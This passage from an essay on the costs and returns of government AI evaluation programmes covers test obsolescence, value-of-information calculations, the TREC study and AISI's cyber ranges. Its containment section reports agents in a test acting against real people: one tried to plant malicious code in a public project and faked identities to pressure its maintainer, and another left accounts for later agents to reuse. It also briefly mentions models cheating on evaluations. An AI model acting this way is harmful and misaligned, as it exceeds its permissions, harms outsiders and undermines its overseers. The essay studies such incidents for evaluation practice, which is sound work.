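2. Anything that loses its use that fast costs a lot each year to keep current.
3. Anything that costs a lot each year to keep current is a poor investment.

Tests often stop being useful for ranking the best models within a year or two, though GPQA lasted two and a half years. They are less likely to become outdated that quickly for other uses, such as checking when open models acquire a dangerous ability.

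The claim about cost is true only relative to the price of the test. A £20,000 test that lasts six months costs £40,000 a year to replace, much less than the £200,000 a year for a £1 million test that lasts five years. For a stock of a given value, though, the claim follows from the steady-state equation, since the replacement cost rises in proportion to δ.

The argument fails at the last premise, because it leaves out the benefits. If ρ is the yearly return that the government could earn by using the money elsewhere, a stock K is worth maintaining when its yearly benefits exceed

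(δ + ρ)K.

Suppose ρ is 3.5%. A £10 million stock that halves in value every year has to produce benefits of more than £5.35 million a year, while one that halves every five years has to produce more than £1.64 million. If better decisions based on the faster-decaying stock are worth £8 million a year and those based on the slower one are worth £1.5 million, the faster-decaying stock is the better investment by a wide margin. These benefit figures are invented, and real ones are much harder to estimate than δ, but δ alone can't show which stock is the better investment.

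Contrary to the premise, a test's benefits can also continue after the test is obsolete. If hospitals fix a weakness in their networks because of a test result, the weakness stays fixed after the test has become too easy for every new model.

One disadvantage of a short life is that it leaves little time for the benefits to arrive. A three-month delay hardly matters for a bridge that will stand for eighty years, but it wastes half the life of a test that stays useful for six months. An evaluator that has to wait three months for access to a model, or for an official to read its report, may therefore be a poor investment even if its tests are excellent.

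### Weather observation and disease surveillance

Governments already pay every year for information that expires much faster than an AI test. A temperature reading is useful for tomorrow's forecast but almost useless for next week's. The Met Office's £327 million of research and development spending in 2026/27 is more than five times the AI Security Institute's £60 million. DSIT puts the lifetime cost of the Met Office's supercomputer programme, which runs from 2018 to 2032, at £1.24 billion. It would be a mistake to judge equipment that lasts for years by the life of a forecast, which is only days. Old readings are also useful as a record of how the climate has changed.

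AI tests, however, can become outdated as AI systems improve, whereas a thermometer that worked last year will still work this year. Disease surveillance is a closer comparison. A hospital can't use last winter's flu count to work out how many beds it needs this week, and laboratories sometimes have to update their tests because viruses mutate. A health service that stopped paying for surveillance because the information kept expiring would have to guess about every new outbreak.

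The accounting treatment of these services doesn't reflect how useful they are either. Disease-monitoring programmes and the Met Office both provide early warnings, but much of the Met Office's spending is capital, while a disease-monitoring programme would normally be a running cost because HM Treasury rules don't count routine surveillance as research.

The comparison shows that something can expire quickly and still be worth buying, but it doesn't show that AI evaluation is worth buying. People know roughly what to do when a storm is coming, and forecasters can check every day whether they were right. Officials have much less experience acting on AI test results. Neither comparison accounts for contamination, because publishing last year's rainfall doesn't make this year's harder to measure.

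### Why recurring costs are easier to cut

A defender of the original argument can accept all this and reply that recurring spending is fragile. A bridge remains even if a later government cuts the budget, but five years of paying for AI tests leaves mostly old tests, and a later government can end the programme by not renewing its funding.

The stock equation supports this reply. If funding stops, a £10 million stock that halves in value every year is worth £5 million after one year and £0.3 million after five. The 60/40 mixture falls to £7.2 million after one year and £4.5 million after three. A government also can't protect the programme by stockpiling, because tests bought now for use in 2031 would probably be too easy by then, so it has to rely on future governments to keep paying.

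British budget rules protect investment more than running costs. HM Treasury guidance generally lets departments move money from the resource budget, which covers running costs, to the capital budget, but forbids the reverse. A department can therefore cut running costs to pay for a building. If a project runs late, a department as large as DSIT can normally carry forward 1.5% of its capital budget to the next year, but only 0.75% of its resource budget. At DSIT's 2026/27 budgets, that comes to about £228 million of capital and £7 million for running costs.

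The fiscal rules also favour investment, but the advantage is smaller than it seems for tests that expire quickly. The government aims to balance its current budget, which includes depreciation but not new investment. Suppose it starts with no tests and invests £5 million a year in them, and statisticians write off half the stock's value each year. Depreciation is zero in the first year, £2.5 million in the second, £3.75 million in the third, and then approaches £5 million. Classifying the tests as investment therefore delays the charge to the current budget by only a few years. Statisticians would probably give tests the same average life as other research, which would make the delay longer.

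These rules set out what departments may do, but they don't show that ministers cut running costs more often. The capital label didn't prevent the 13% cut to the AI Security Institute's budget. It stops the department from moving the institute's money into office costs, but the department can still move that money freely to other projects in its capital budget, such as quantum computing or space research.

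Multi-year commitments help more than the label given to the spending. The research plan gives the institute figures up to 2029/30, whereas the government has set resource budgets only up to 2028/29. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the plan as the first multi-year budget since 2022 and said that it gives researchers more security and ability to plan. The figures can still change, as they did when the 2026 Budget added £120 million, which benefited the institute.

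An estimate of a programme's value should therefore allow for the chance that funding ends early. If a programme has a 20% chance of cancellation each year and needs two years to produce its first useful result, it has a 64% chance of lasting that long. If it can produce one in six months, the chance is about 89%. An evaluator with insecure funding has good reason to build small tests quickly, even if a larger test would cost less per year of useful life.

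## What a recurring evaluation programme returns

A test pays for itself if its results improve decisions by more than the test costs. Economists call the expected improvement the value of information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as the benefit of a more precise estimate or a lower chance of a wrong decision, and health economists use it to judge whether a clinical trial is worth running. The same calculation works for AI tests, and it shows how a test that stays useful for only six months can be worth buying.

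### One decision within six months

*Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design*, a paper on clinical trials, defines the value of information as the difference between two expected payoffs. If d is a possible decision, NB(d) its net benefit and y the result of the test, the value is

V = E_y[ max_d E(NB(d) | y) ] − max_d E(NB(d)).

The first term is the expected value of the best choice after each possible result, averaged over the results according to how likely they are. The second term is the expected value of the best choice given what is known now.

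The hypothetical network test costs £1 million to build. If it lasts six months and the evaluator runs it on four models at £50,000 each, the total is £1.2 million. Suppose three of the models are minor updates that officials would do nothing about, whatever the result. The fourth is much stronger. Before its release, an official has to decide whether to tell hospitals and banks to tighten their defences, which would cost them £10 million. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can break into their networks. If it can, the warning would prevent £40 million of damage.

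Without the test, she would expect a warning to prevent £8 million of damage (20% of £40 million) at a cost of £10 million, so she wouldn't issue one. With a perfect test, she would warn only if the model was dangerous, and gain £30 million in 20% of cases, or £6 million on average. A real test makes mistakes. If it raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, its value is

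0.2 × 0.9 × £30m − 0.8 × 0.1 × £10m = £4.6m.

The government is £3.4 million better off on average after the £1.2 million cost, even though three of the four results changed nothing and the test is useless six months later.

The £6 million is the value of perfect information. It is the most that any study of the question can be worth, as *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* notes about a surgical trial. An official can therefore reject a £7 million test of this model without knowing how accurate the test would be.

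An evaluator with a continuous programme must replace the test every six months, whether or not such a decision comes up. The £4.6 million from one decision pays for 3.8 replacements, so the programme breaks even if a decision of this size comes up about every 23 months.

### Results that are late, wrong or ignored

Suppose the damage in the example would occur evenly over the six months after the model's release. Each month of delay then means that a warning prevents £6.7 million less damage, while the precautions still cost £10 million. The value of the test falls by £1.2 million a month, which is also what the test costs. After three months, the result is worth £1 million, less than the cost of the test. After four months, it is worth nothing, because the official can no longer expect a warning to prevent enough damage to cover the £10 million cost of the precautions.

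Less accurate tests are worth less. If the network test caught 60% of dangerous models and raised false alarms about 30% of harmless ones, its value would fall to £1.2 million and it would just break even. If it caught 50% and raised false alarms about 40%, it would be worth nothing, because the official would do better to ignore it.

An official who knows how inaccurate a test is can always ignore it, so she loses at most what it cost. She can lose more if she trusts it too much. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. Without a test, she would issue the warning, for an expected gain of £2 million. If she believes the test catches 90% of dangerous models but it really catches 20%, she will usually withhold the warning when the model is dangerous. Her expected gain falls to £1.1 million, a loss of £0.9 million on top of the cost of the test. Evaluators risk this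 kind of error when they give an agent a poor harness or too little compute, and the UK AI Security Institute's experiments with token limits suggest that the error can be large.

A result also has no value if it can't change the decision. With the original 90% and 10% accuracy, the network test is worthless if the official puts the chance of danger below 3.6%, because a warning would not be worth its cost even after an alarm. It is also worthless if she puts the chance above 75%, because she would issue the warning even after a reassuring result. The test is worth most, £6 million, when she puts the chance at 25%, because warning and not warning then look equally good. A government should therefore hesitate to pay for a test when it has already made up its mind, even if the subject is important.

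Sometimes the official wants to act but isn't allowed to. If her superiors block three warnings out of four, the test's value falls to £1.15 million, slightly less than it cost. Warning hospitals at least requires no legal powers. The House bill would give the American evaluation centre no enforcement powers, so a result that justified delaying a release would be useful only if the developer agreed or another part of government could step in.

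### How long medical evidence stays relevant

The standard way for medical researchers to account for how long information stays useful is to multiply its value per patient by the number of patients a year and the number of years for which the result will matter. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* calls this period the decision relevance horizon and reports that analysts have used values from 5 to 15 years. The horizon depends on how soon new treatments or price cuts will change the choice of treatment, so it tends to be shorter for cancer than for rare diseases. Waiting for results uses up part of it. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, a pilot study for the US National Cancer Institute, assumed a horizon of ten years and allowed for the time each trial would take to recruit and follow its patients.

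The estimated value of a trial can depend heavily on the time horizon chosen. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* estimated that a further trial could be worth at most £37 million to £170 million over ten years but only £8 million to £36 million over two, a fall almost proportional to the reduction in time.

A shorter period can also reduce the value to nothing. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* considered programmes to reduce drinking among people with HIV in East Africa. If a programme ran for 20 years, perfect information about it was worth up to $14.8 million. If it ran for ten years or five, the information was worth nothing at the prices per year of healthy life that the World Health Organization recommended for the region. Presumably the programme was such poor value over these shorter periods that no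 plausible trial result would have justified it.

The results of an AI test stay useful for a much shorter time than those of a clinical trial, and they inform a handful of decisions instead of the treatment of thousands of patients every year. More must be at stake in each decision to make up for this. In the network example, one warning covers every hospital and bank in the country.

### TREC, a new search test every year

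The sums in the network example are invented, but economists have estimated the return on a real programme that kept replacing its tests. That programme, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), is a yearly competition for search software that the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992.

A TREC test consists of a collection of documents, a set of queries, and a list of the documents relevant to each query. The first collection had about 750,000 documents, roughly 60 times as many as the largest in common use before it. Nobody could check that many by hand for every query. Instead, each participant returns its 1,000 best documents per query, NIST pools documents from all the entries, and assessors judge only the pool (Voorhees, *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*).

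The cycle takes a year. Organisers choose the topics in December, release documents around March and queries in early summer, collect the entries in August, and discuss the results at a workshop in November. They divide the competition into tracks for different kinds of search, such as web pages, video, spam or genetics papers, and add and drop tracks as interests change. Of the 23 tracks that had ended by 2007, 14 ran for three years or less. But some moved elsewhere. The video track, for example, became a separate workshop.

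### How RTI estimated the return

NIST hired RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, to work out whether TREC had been worth its cost. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) puts total investment from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 prices, or about $1.5 million a year. NIST paid $11.2 million of this, the defence research agency DARPA $5.9 million, other government bodies (including intelligence agencies) $10.1 million, and organisations outside government $1.9 million. One sentence in the report gives the total as $41.7 million, but the yearly figures add up to $29.0 million. Participants spent another $1 million on fees and travel.

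The benefits came to $105 million for the organisations that answered a survey. When Rowe and colleagues assumed that other American organisations had gained as much per dollar of research spending, the total rose to $153 million. They then discounted costs and benefits by 7% a year, so that a dollar in 1998 counts as 62 cents in 1991. After discounting, the costs were $15.9 million. The benefits were $53.3 million for the survey respondents alone, a benefit-cost ratio of 3.35, and $80.7 million with the other organisations included, a ratio of 5.07.

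The choice of discount rate hardly matters here because TREC spent money and produced benefits every year, with a net loss only in 1991, before the first competition. The rate is critical for a dam, where the costs come decades before most of the benefits. Without any discounting, TREC's lower ratio would be 3.50.

These benefits are measured against a counterfactual in which nobody set up anything like TREC for the whole period. Rowe and colleagues concede that another agency, in America or abroad, might eventually have done so. If one had started an equally good and equally expensive programme in 1997, only the years up to 1996 would count, with discounted benefits of about $10.7 million and costs of $5.8 million. The ratio of benefits to costs would fall from 3.35 to 1.8, so TREC would still have been worth funding.

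The benefits themselves are the respondents' own estimates. RTI had hoped to ask how many hours of work TREC had saved, but researchers found it hard to imagine what they would have done without it. The survey instead asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to their organisation's research, then raised or lowered the amount depending on the answer. Economists call this a bidding game. The amount was

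A = X(M + P·W),

where X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC, M the yearly fee for joining a consortium that supplies similar data ($200,000 for companies), W the yearly cost of its search researchers, and P a percentage that started at 50%.

A company that employed 20 search researchers at the assumed $146,000 each and had used TREC for ten years would first have been asked whether TREC had contributed at least $16.6 million. The next amount would have been $9.3 million if the respondent said no and $22.5 million if the respondent said yes. People who have no firm figure in mind tend to stay near the first one they hear. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this starting-point bias, but they considered the simpler method necessary because better ones need larger samples.

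### Weaknesses in the estimate

The sample was small. Of 404 people who responded, only 93 said they worked for American organisations, and 61 of those were at universities or academic laboratories. Yet companies accounted for $90 million of the lower benefit estimate of $105 million. Only 13 respondents at American search companies put a value on their past use of TREC. Their answers averaged $6.5 million and ranged from $0.1 million to $27.6 million. The highest answer alone could account for a quarter of the lower estimate.

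RTI recruited these respondents partly through TREC's own mailing list and told them that the survey would help TREC with its planning, so those who relied on the programme also had an interest in making it look valuable. Rowe and colleagues describe the sample as "somewhat biased". Organisations that ignored the survey probably gained less from TREC than those that answered it, which is a good reason to prefer the lower ratio.

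Company respondents mostly thought about what it would have cost to reach the same quality in the same time without TREC. This can overstate the benefit, because a firm that would have needed $5 million to build its own document collection might have decided not to build one. Several researchers said in interviews that they would have chosen different projects without TREC.

Some costs seem to be missing too. The figures include only $61,000 of investment for 1997, although 51 organisations took part that year. If the true cost was close to the average for 1996 and 1998, the lower ratio falls from 3.35 to about 3.1. The costs also exclude the time participants spent competing, on the grounds that they would have been doing research anyway.

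The largest omission, by contrast, lowers the ratios, which include no benefit to people who use search engines. Survey respondents thought, on average, that web search had become 215% faster at meeting a need between 1999 and 2009 and that TREC was responsible for 32% of the improvement. On those figures, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. Even at $1 an hour, 3.15 billion hours would be worth over 100 times the entire investment. RTI was right to leave this benefit out, because the result would have depended almost entirely on the respondents' guess of 32%.

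Other evidence that TREC improved search is encouraging but comes from people close to the programme. Harman (2001), in *The Importance of Focused Evaluations*, credits TREC with spreading techniques from one system to another, but she founded it. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), in *Information about Information*, found that research organisations that used TREC were better at retrieval than those that didn't, but all three had worked on the RTI study. The difference may also have arisen because strong research groups were more likely to take part.

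NIST has presented the result less cautiously than the study did. Its *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, a 2016 speech, says that every dollar invested created $3 to $5 of benefits, without mentioning that the benefits were survey respondents' own valuations.

### What researchers kept using

Much of what NIST made for TREC was also useful outside the competition. In the survey, 71% of the American respondents had used TREC's evaluation methods on other document collections, and 47% had used its collections for tasks TREC never studied. These shares are probably lower among all search researchers, since the sample favoured enthusiasts. The study also doesn't divide the $105 million between methods, collections, papers and workshops, so it can't show how much this reuse was worth.

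TREC did fall behind in web search, the fastest-moving part of its field. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval" but had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections didn't keep up with the size of those that search companies used. By 2008, popular search engines claimed to index 20 billion pages or more. A technique that works well on a million documents may fail on billions, much as an AI model that can do a two-hour task may fail at one that takes a week.

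The estimated benefits fit his account. They peaked at $9.4 million in 2001 and had fallen to $6.4 million by 2009, while spending stayed about the same. RTI's own explanation is that the spread of personal computers and the internet made the late 1990s unusually productive. Either way, TREC was still returning several times its yearly cost at the end of the period. Respondents valued a further year at $5.2 million, against a cost of $1.7 million, although one company's answer could account for about half of that value.

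### Whether the result applies to AI

TREC shows that a programme can be a good investment even if it has to keep buying new tests. It is much weaker evidence of how much an AI evaluation programme would return.

TREC saved researchers money, whereas a government tests AI models mainly to prevent harm. Researchers can at least guess how much they saved, but nobody can easily tell whether hospitals would have been attacked if officials hadn't warned them. TREC's savings also depended on anyone being able to obtain its collections, queries and answers after the competition. A government has to keep many of its AI tests secret to avoid contamination, so outside researchers would save less.

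AI has also improved much faster than search systems did. Voorhees reports that the effectiveness of search systems doubled in TREC's first six years. AI models saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4 in fourteen months. When tests become obsolete sooner, they have less time to produce benefits.

Successful programmes are also more likely to be studied. An agency has little reason to commission an economic assessment of a competition that nobody entered, and RTI would have had no users to survey. The return on TREC is therefore weak evidence of the average return on public evaluation programmes.

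These problems would have to be severe to turn the lower estimate into a loss. TREC cost $15.9 million, so it would have broken even if its true benefits were only 30% of the $53.3 million survey figure, or $16.0 million. That margin could absorb any one of several large errors, such as respondents overstating the benefits threefold or, in an AI programme with the same costs and the same benefits per month of use, tests lasting only a third as long. A government that funded ten programmes as expensive as TREC would break even if three did as well as TREC and seven produced nothing.

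The margin is too small to cover several such errors at once. If respondents overstated the benefits twofold and AI tests lasted half as long, the ratio would be 3.35/4, or 0.84, and the programme would lose money.

The ratio also cannot be scaled up to a modern budget. Multiplying the UK AI Security Institute's £60 million a year by 3.35 gives £201 million, but that number means very little, because TREC got its return from about $1.5 million a year, spent on a problem nobody else was working on. The next few million dollars might have produced much less.

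### Measuring the return on AI tests

An AI evaluator could collect better evidence than a survey 18 years later. Before each test, the official who asked for it could write down what she would do without the result, how likely she thinks each outcome is, and which result would change her mind. These answers, along with estimates of the damage at stake and the test's accuracy, are the inputs to the value-of-information formula. She would still have to guess the damage, but she couldn't adjust her other answers afterwards to make the test look useful.

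Counting only the decisions that changed would undervalue the programme. In the network example, the test gives a warning in 26% of cases, and otherwise the official does what she would have done anyway. An evaluator that informed three such decisions in five years would slightly more than break even, yet it would have a 41% chance of changing none of them. In that case, budget reviewers could easily conclude that the tests had been a waste of money.

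## Which parts of an evaluation programme last

When a test stops being useful, evaluators can often reuse parts of it in the next one. Most of the American researchers surveyed about TREC, for example, had reused its methods. The parts of a programme that outlast a particular test are its durable core, and a larger core makes each replacement test cheaper.

### Task items

Individual tasks usually stop being useful first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 short hacking tasks that each test a specific skill. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Six of the 96 tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that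 by May the same model solved all six on every attempt.

AISI has kept these tasks usable for measuring trends by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. But scores under such a low limit don't show how dangerous these models are.

Old tasks are more useful for tracking open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 of the 96 tasks to allow comparison with earlier years. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Across all its hacking tests, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A task that no longer challenges the best closed models is therefore perhaps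 useful for another half-year on open ones, and less if the gap keeps narrowing.

### Environments and "The Last Ones"

Environments can outlast the tasks inside them, but they need more upkeep. The best-documented case is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least as large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, which the earlier version had been unable to complete.

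The institute and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. By then, four closed models had completed the attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

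The Last Ones therefore lost its uses one at a time. From April, it could no longer show that the best models were incapable of such an attack. In July, it stopped giving advance warning about open models, because Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten attempts (consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%). It could still rank models, since none succeeded every time and their average progress differed widely.

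It is also cheap to keep using. AISI reports that one attempt with the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. Ten attempts with an open model like GLM-5.2 therefore cost under $500, far less than the cost of building a network.

AISI plans to improve its existing ranges (its term for the simulated networks) and add active defenders. The Last Ones has no one watching for intruders, and an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. Adding monitoring and a response to alarms could make the same network a much harder test. AISI could keep the machines and the method of scoring progress, but it would have to redo the 20-hour estimate.

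How well this works is still uncertain. A summary of the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the institute's approach as including defensive tools. Seventeen months later, the ranges that AISI used to compare open and closed models still had no defensive tools, which suggests that adding realistic defences takes longer than it might seem.

Evaluators can also combine old environments into new ones. *RangeFactory* (2026) used AI agents to connect small environments, each with a single known vulnerability, into networks that an attacker has to cross in several stages. This produced 1,148 working networks, four for each of 287 chains of attack. Attacking agents that got into the first machine often failed to get much further, so the networks were challenging. But the networks contain only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which models may know from training, and each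 chain is a single straight route.

### Containment

An environment can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

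AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, as evaluators commonly did. The agents had therefore not broken out of the test environment. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It is now adding finer network controls, monitoring during each run, and checks that every task can be solved in the intended way. Any government that plans to keep an environment for years should budget for similar work.

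In the same incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and an evaluator who treated each one as separate evidence would overestimate the precision of the result.

### Harnesses and shared formats

AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Inspect keeps the tasks, the agent and the grading in separate modules, so an evaluator can replace one without rewriting the others. METR moved to Inspect from its own harness in January 2026, and in June AISI announced that it was open-sourcing more of the software behind its evaluations. Inspect has now been in use for two and a half years, about as long as the science test GPQA took to saturate. Because the code is public, other organisations could maintain it even if AISI lost its funding.

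The instructions and tools that a harness gives an agent become outdated sooner than the software that runs the test. AISI says its simple set-up lowers models' scores, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 percentage points depending on the harness. An evaluator can keep Inspect for years but has to check whether the agent needs better tools with each important new model.

Moving an evaluation to different software can also be hard. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, argue that many evaluation frameworks are tied to one way of building agents or one company's platform. They propose a standard way for any agent to show a grader its answer, the tools it used and some background information. Their software works with four popular agent frameworks, but they describe it as work in progress and have not yet tested whether it makes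 evaluations easier to move.

AI graders create a further dependency, because a developer may withdraw the model that does the grading. Wattamwar and colleagues recommend checking an AI grader against at least 100 examples marked by people, and using it only if a statistic called Cohen's kappa is at least 0.6. If p is the share of cases in which the grader agrees with the experts and e the share expected by chance, then

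κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a grader needs to agree with the experts 80% of the time to reach 0.6. The evaluator can use the same marked examples to check the next grader, so the examples may last longer than the grader. The evaluator will need new examples when better models give kinds of answers that the old examples don't cover.

A shared format for results would help evaluators use each other's work. Hugging Face points out that most published results are a single score, with no record of the exact prompts, tools or individual runs. The Every Eval Ever project has created a common format, and software that converts records from Inspect and other harnesses into it. Other evaluators can then study the original runs instead of paying to repeat them.

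Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the techniques for shortening tests combined. This seems too optimistic because sharing one set of runs between two evaluators saves half the cost, while the shorter agent tests described earlier removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Sharing has the advantage of keeping the hardest tasks. But a government can't publish complete records of a secret test without revealing its contents, so it would have to share them privately with evaluators it trusts.

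### Human baselines

A human baseline, which measures how long a task takes people, stays valid as long as the task and the conditions stay the same. Once models can reliably solve the task, the baseline loses most of its use, although it can still help interpret the results of open models. Because baselines are expensive and changing a task can invalidate them, there is good reason to keep the old task unchanged and build any harder version separately.

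Many baselines are less reliable than they look. AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of its short hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It has few measured times for the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best models. If AISI's estimate for a task is twice the true time, a model that can complete it will seem able to handle tasks twice as long as it really can.

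Changes in how people work may also make baselines outdated. A security specialist who works with an AI assistant will probably finish a task sooner than one who worked alone in 2024. The old time would still measure how hard the task is for an unaided person, but an official could no longer use it to judge how much faster a new model is than the people now doing the job. Evaluators should therefore record which tools people used.

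### Archived results

Old results can answer questions that nobody had in mind when the evaluator ran the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reused existing records from The Last Ones, in which each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The test's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and the researchers treated each milestone as though the agent had submitted an answer at that point. This let them study how progress depends on the number of tokens used without running the attacks again.

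Evaluators also need an archive to measure trends. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When AISI left out any single model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI needed results from older models to make that check, and developers may have withdrawn some of those models by the time an evaluator wants to test them again.

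The harder problem is to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test at the same time. If C is a model's ability, D the test's difficulty and a how steeply scores rise with ability, the expected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Models that took more than one test link the tests together. Suppose a is 1 for both an old test and a new one. Model A took only the old test and scored 27%, which puts its ability 1 unit below the old test's difficulty. Model B scored 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, so its ability is 1 unit above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's. The new test is therefore 2 units harder than the old one. If Model C scores 73% on the new test, its ability is 3 units above the old test's difficulty and 4 units above Model A's, although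 A and C never took the same test. The formula predicts that C would score about 95% on the old test.

The link is accurate only if Model B's results are. Suppose B would have scored 50% on the old test but reached 73% by remembering answers. The new test is then actually only 1 unit harder than the old one, and C is 3 units ahead of A instead of 4. Every later comparison that depends on this link would contain the same error, so it is safer to link the tests with several models from different developers.

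To link the two tests well, an evaluator must also introduce the new one, and have the linking models take both, before the old one saturates. Near the maximum score, one lucky answer can greatly change a model's estimated ability. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct answers raises the estimate by 0.04 units, but going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.7.

The American evaluation centre, CAISI, uses a similar method to combine results from several hacking tests. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them. The estimate for Kimi K3 was unusually uncertain because UK AISI and CAISI based it on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Combining tests this way also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is more plausible for hacking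 alone than for hacking, mathematics and biology together.

### Methods

Evaluation methods can last for decades. CAISI's way of combining tests comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests in the 1950s and 1960s. The equations don't depend on which questions are in the test, so they work equally well after the questions change.

Some methods become outdated when AI systems start to behave in new ways. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave an example in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Evaluators used to judge a flight-booking agent by checking whether it had booked the right flight. That check misses serious mistakes along the way, so evaluators now have to examine all the agent's steps. METR's rules for scoring cheating had a similar problem, because the choice of rule hardly matters until a model cheats often.

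People also have to revise methods and explain them to others. In November 2026 the American centre asked for public comments on the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is how much more capable AI help makes a person. Guidance like this costs little compared with a new test, and other evaluators can use it even if the centre's own programme ends.

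### Staff

Experienced staff know things that aren't in a programme's files, such as why they abandoned an earlier version of a task or which strange results turned out to be grading errors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's small team as among the strongest technical groups in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended.

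A team can last longer than any of its members, provided that people don't leave too quickly. The "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios proposed for CAISI would mean regular turnover. If a tour lasts T years and a newcomer takes τ years to become fully useful, the fully useful share of the team is roughly

1 − τ/T.

Staff who serve two-year tours and need six months of training are fully trained for 75% of their tour. Four-year tours would raise that to 87.5%. If the two-year tours start at evenly spaced times, only about 42% of the people who built a test will still be there fourteen months later, which is how long FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted. Short tours can still be worthwhile if they attract people who would never take a permanent government job, but they make good records more important.

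Evaluators can also use contractors. AISI credits the security company SpecterOps in *Cyber Ranges for AI* with helping to design and build its cyber ranges. Contractors let an evaluator expand quickly without recruiting staff, but another organisation then holds some of the knowledge needed to repair or extend the networks, and it may raise its prices or lose its own specialists.

### Access to models

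Evaluators can test new closed models only while the developers cooperate. AISI gets some models with the safeguards against hacking switched off, because the developers treat it as a trusted partner. It also needs access to updates, since the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI tested in April.

Open models are an exception, because the developer can't withdraw or change a copy that an evaluator has downloaded. The two governments tested Kimi K3 before its planned release as an open model, and the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run.

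Events at CAISI in 2026 show how fragile a government evaluator can be. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, and the agreements may still be in force. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

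The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, became acting director. By October, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, AP found that the centre still had no permanent leader and that White House officials had asked its staff to report to them informally.

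The halt in publication was partial. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, and CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2 in a report with figures from mid-July. Both models are Chinese, so the restriction may have applied mainly to reports on American ones. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark and the draft guidance that followed in November show that the centre was still working, but outsiders could learn less about the models it tested.

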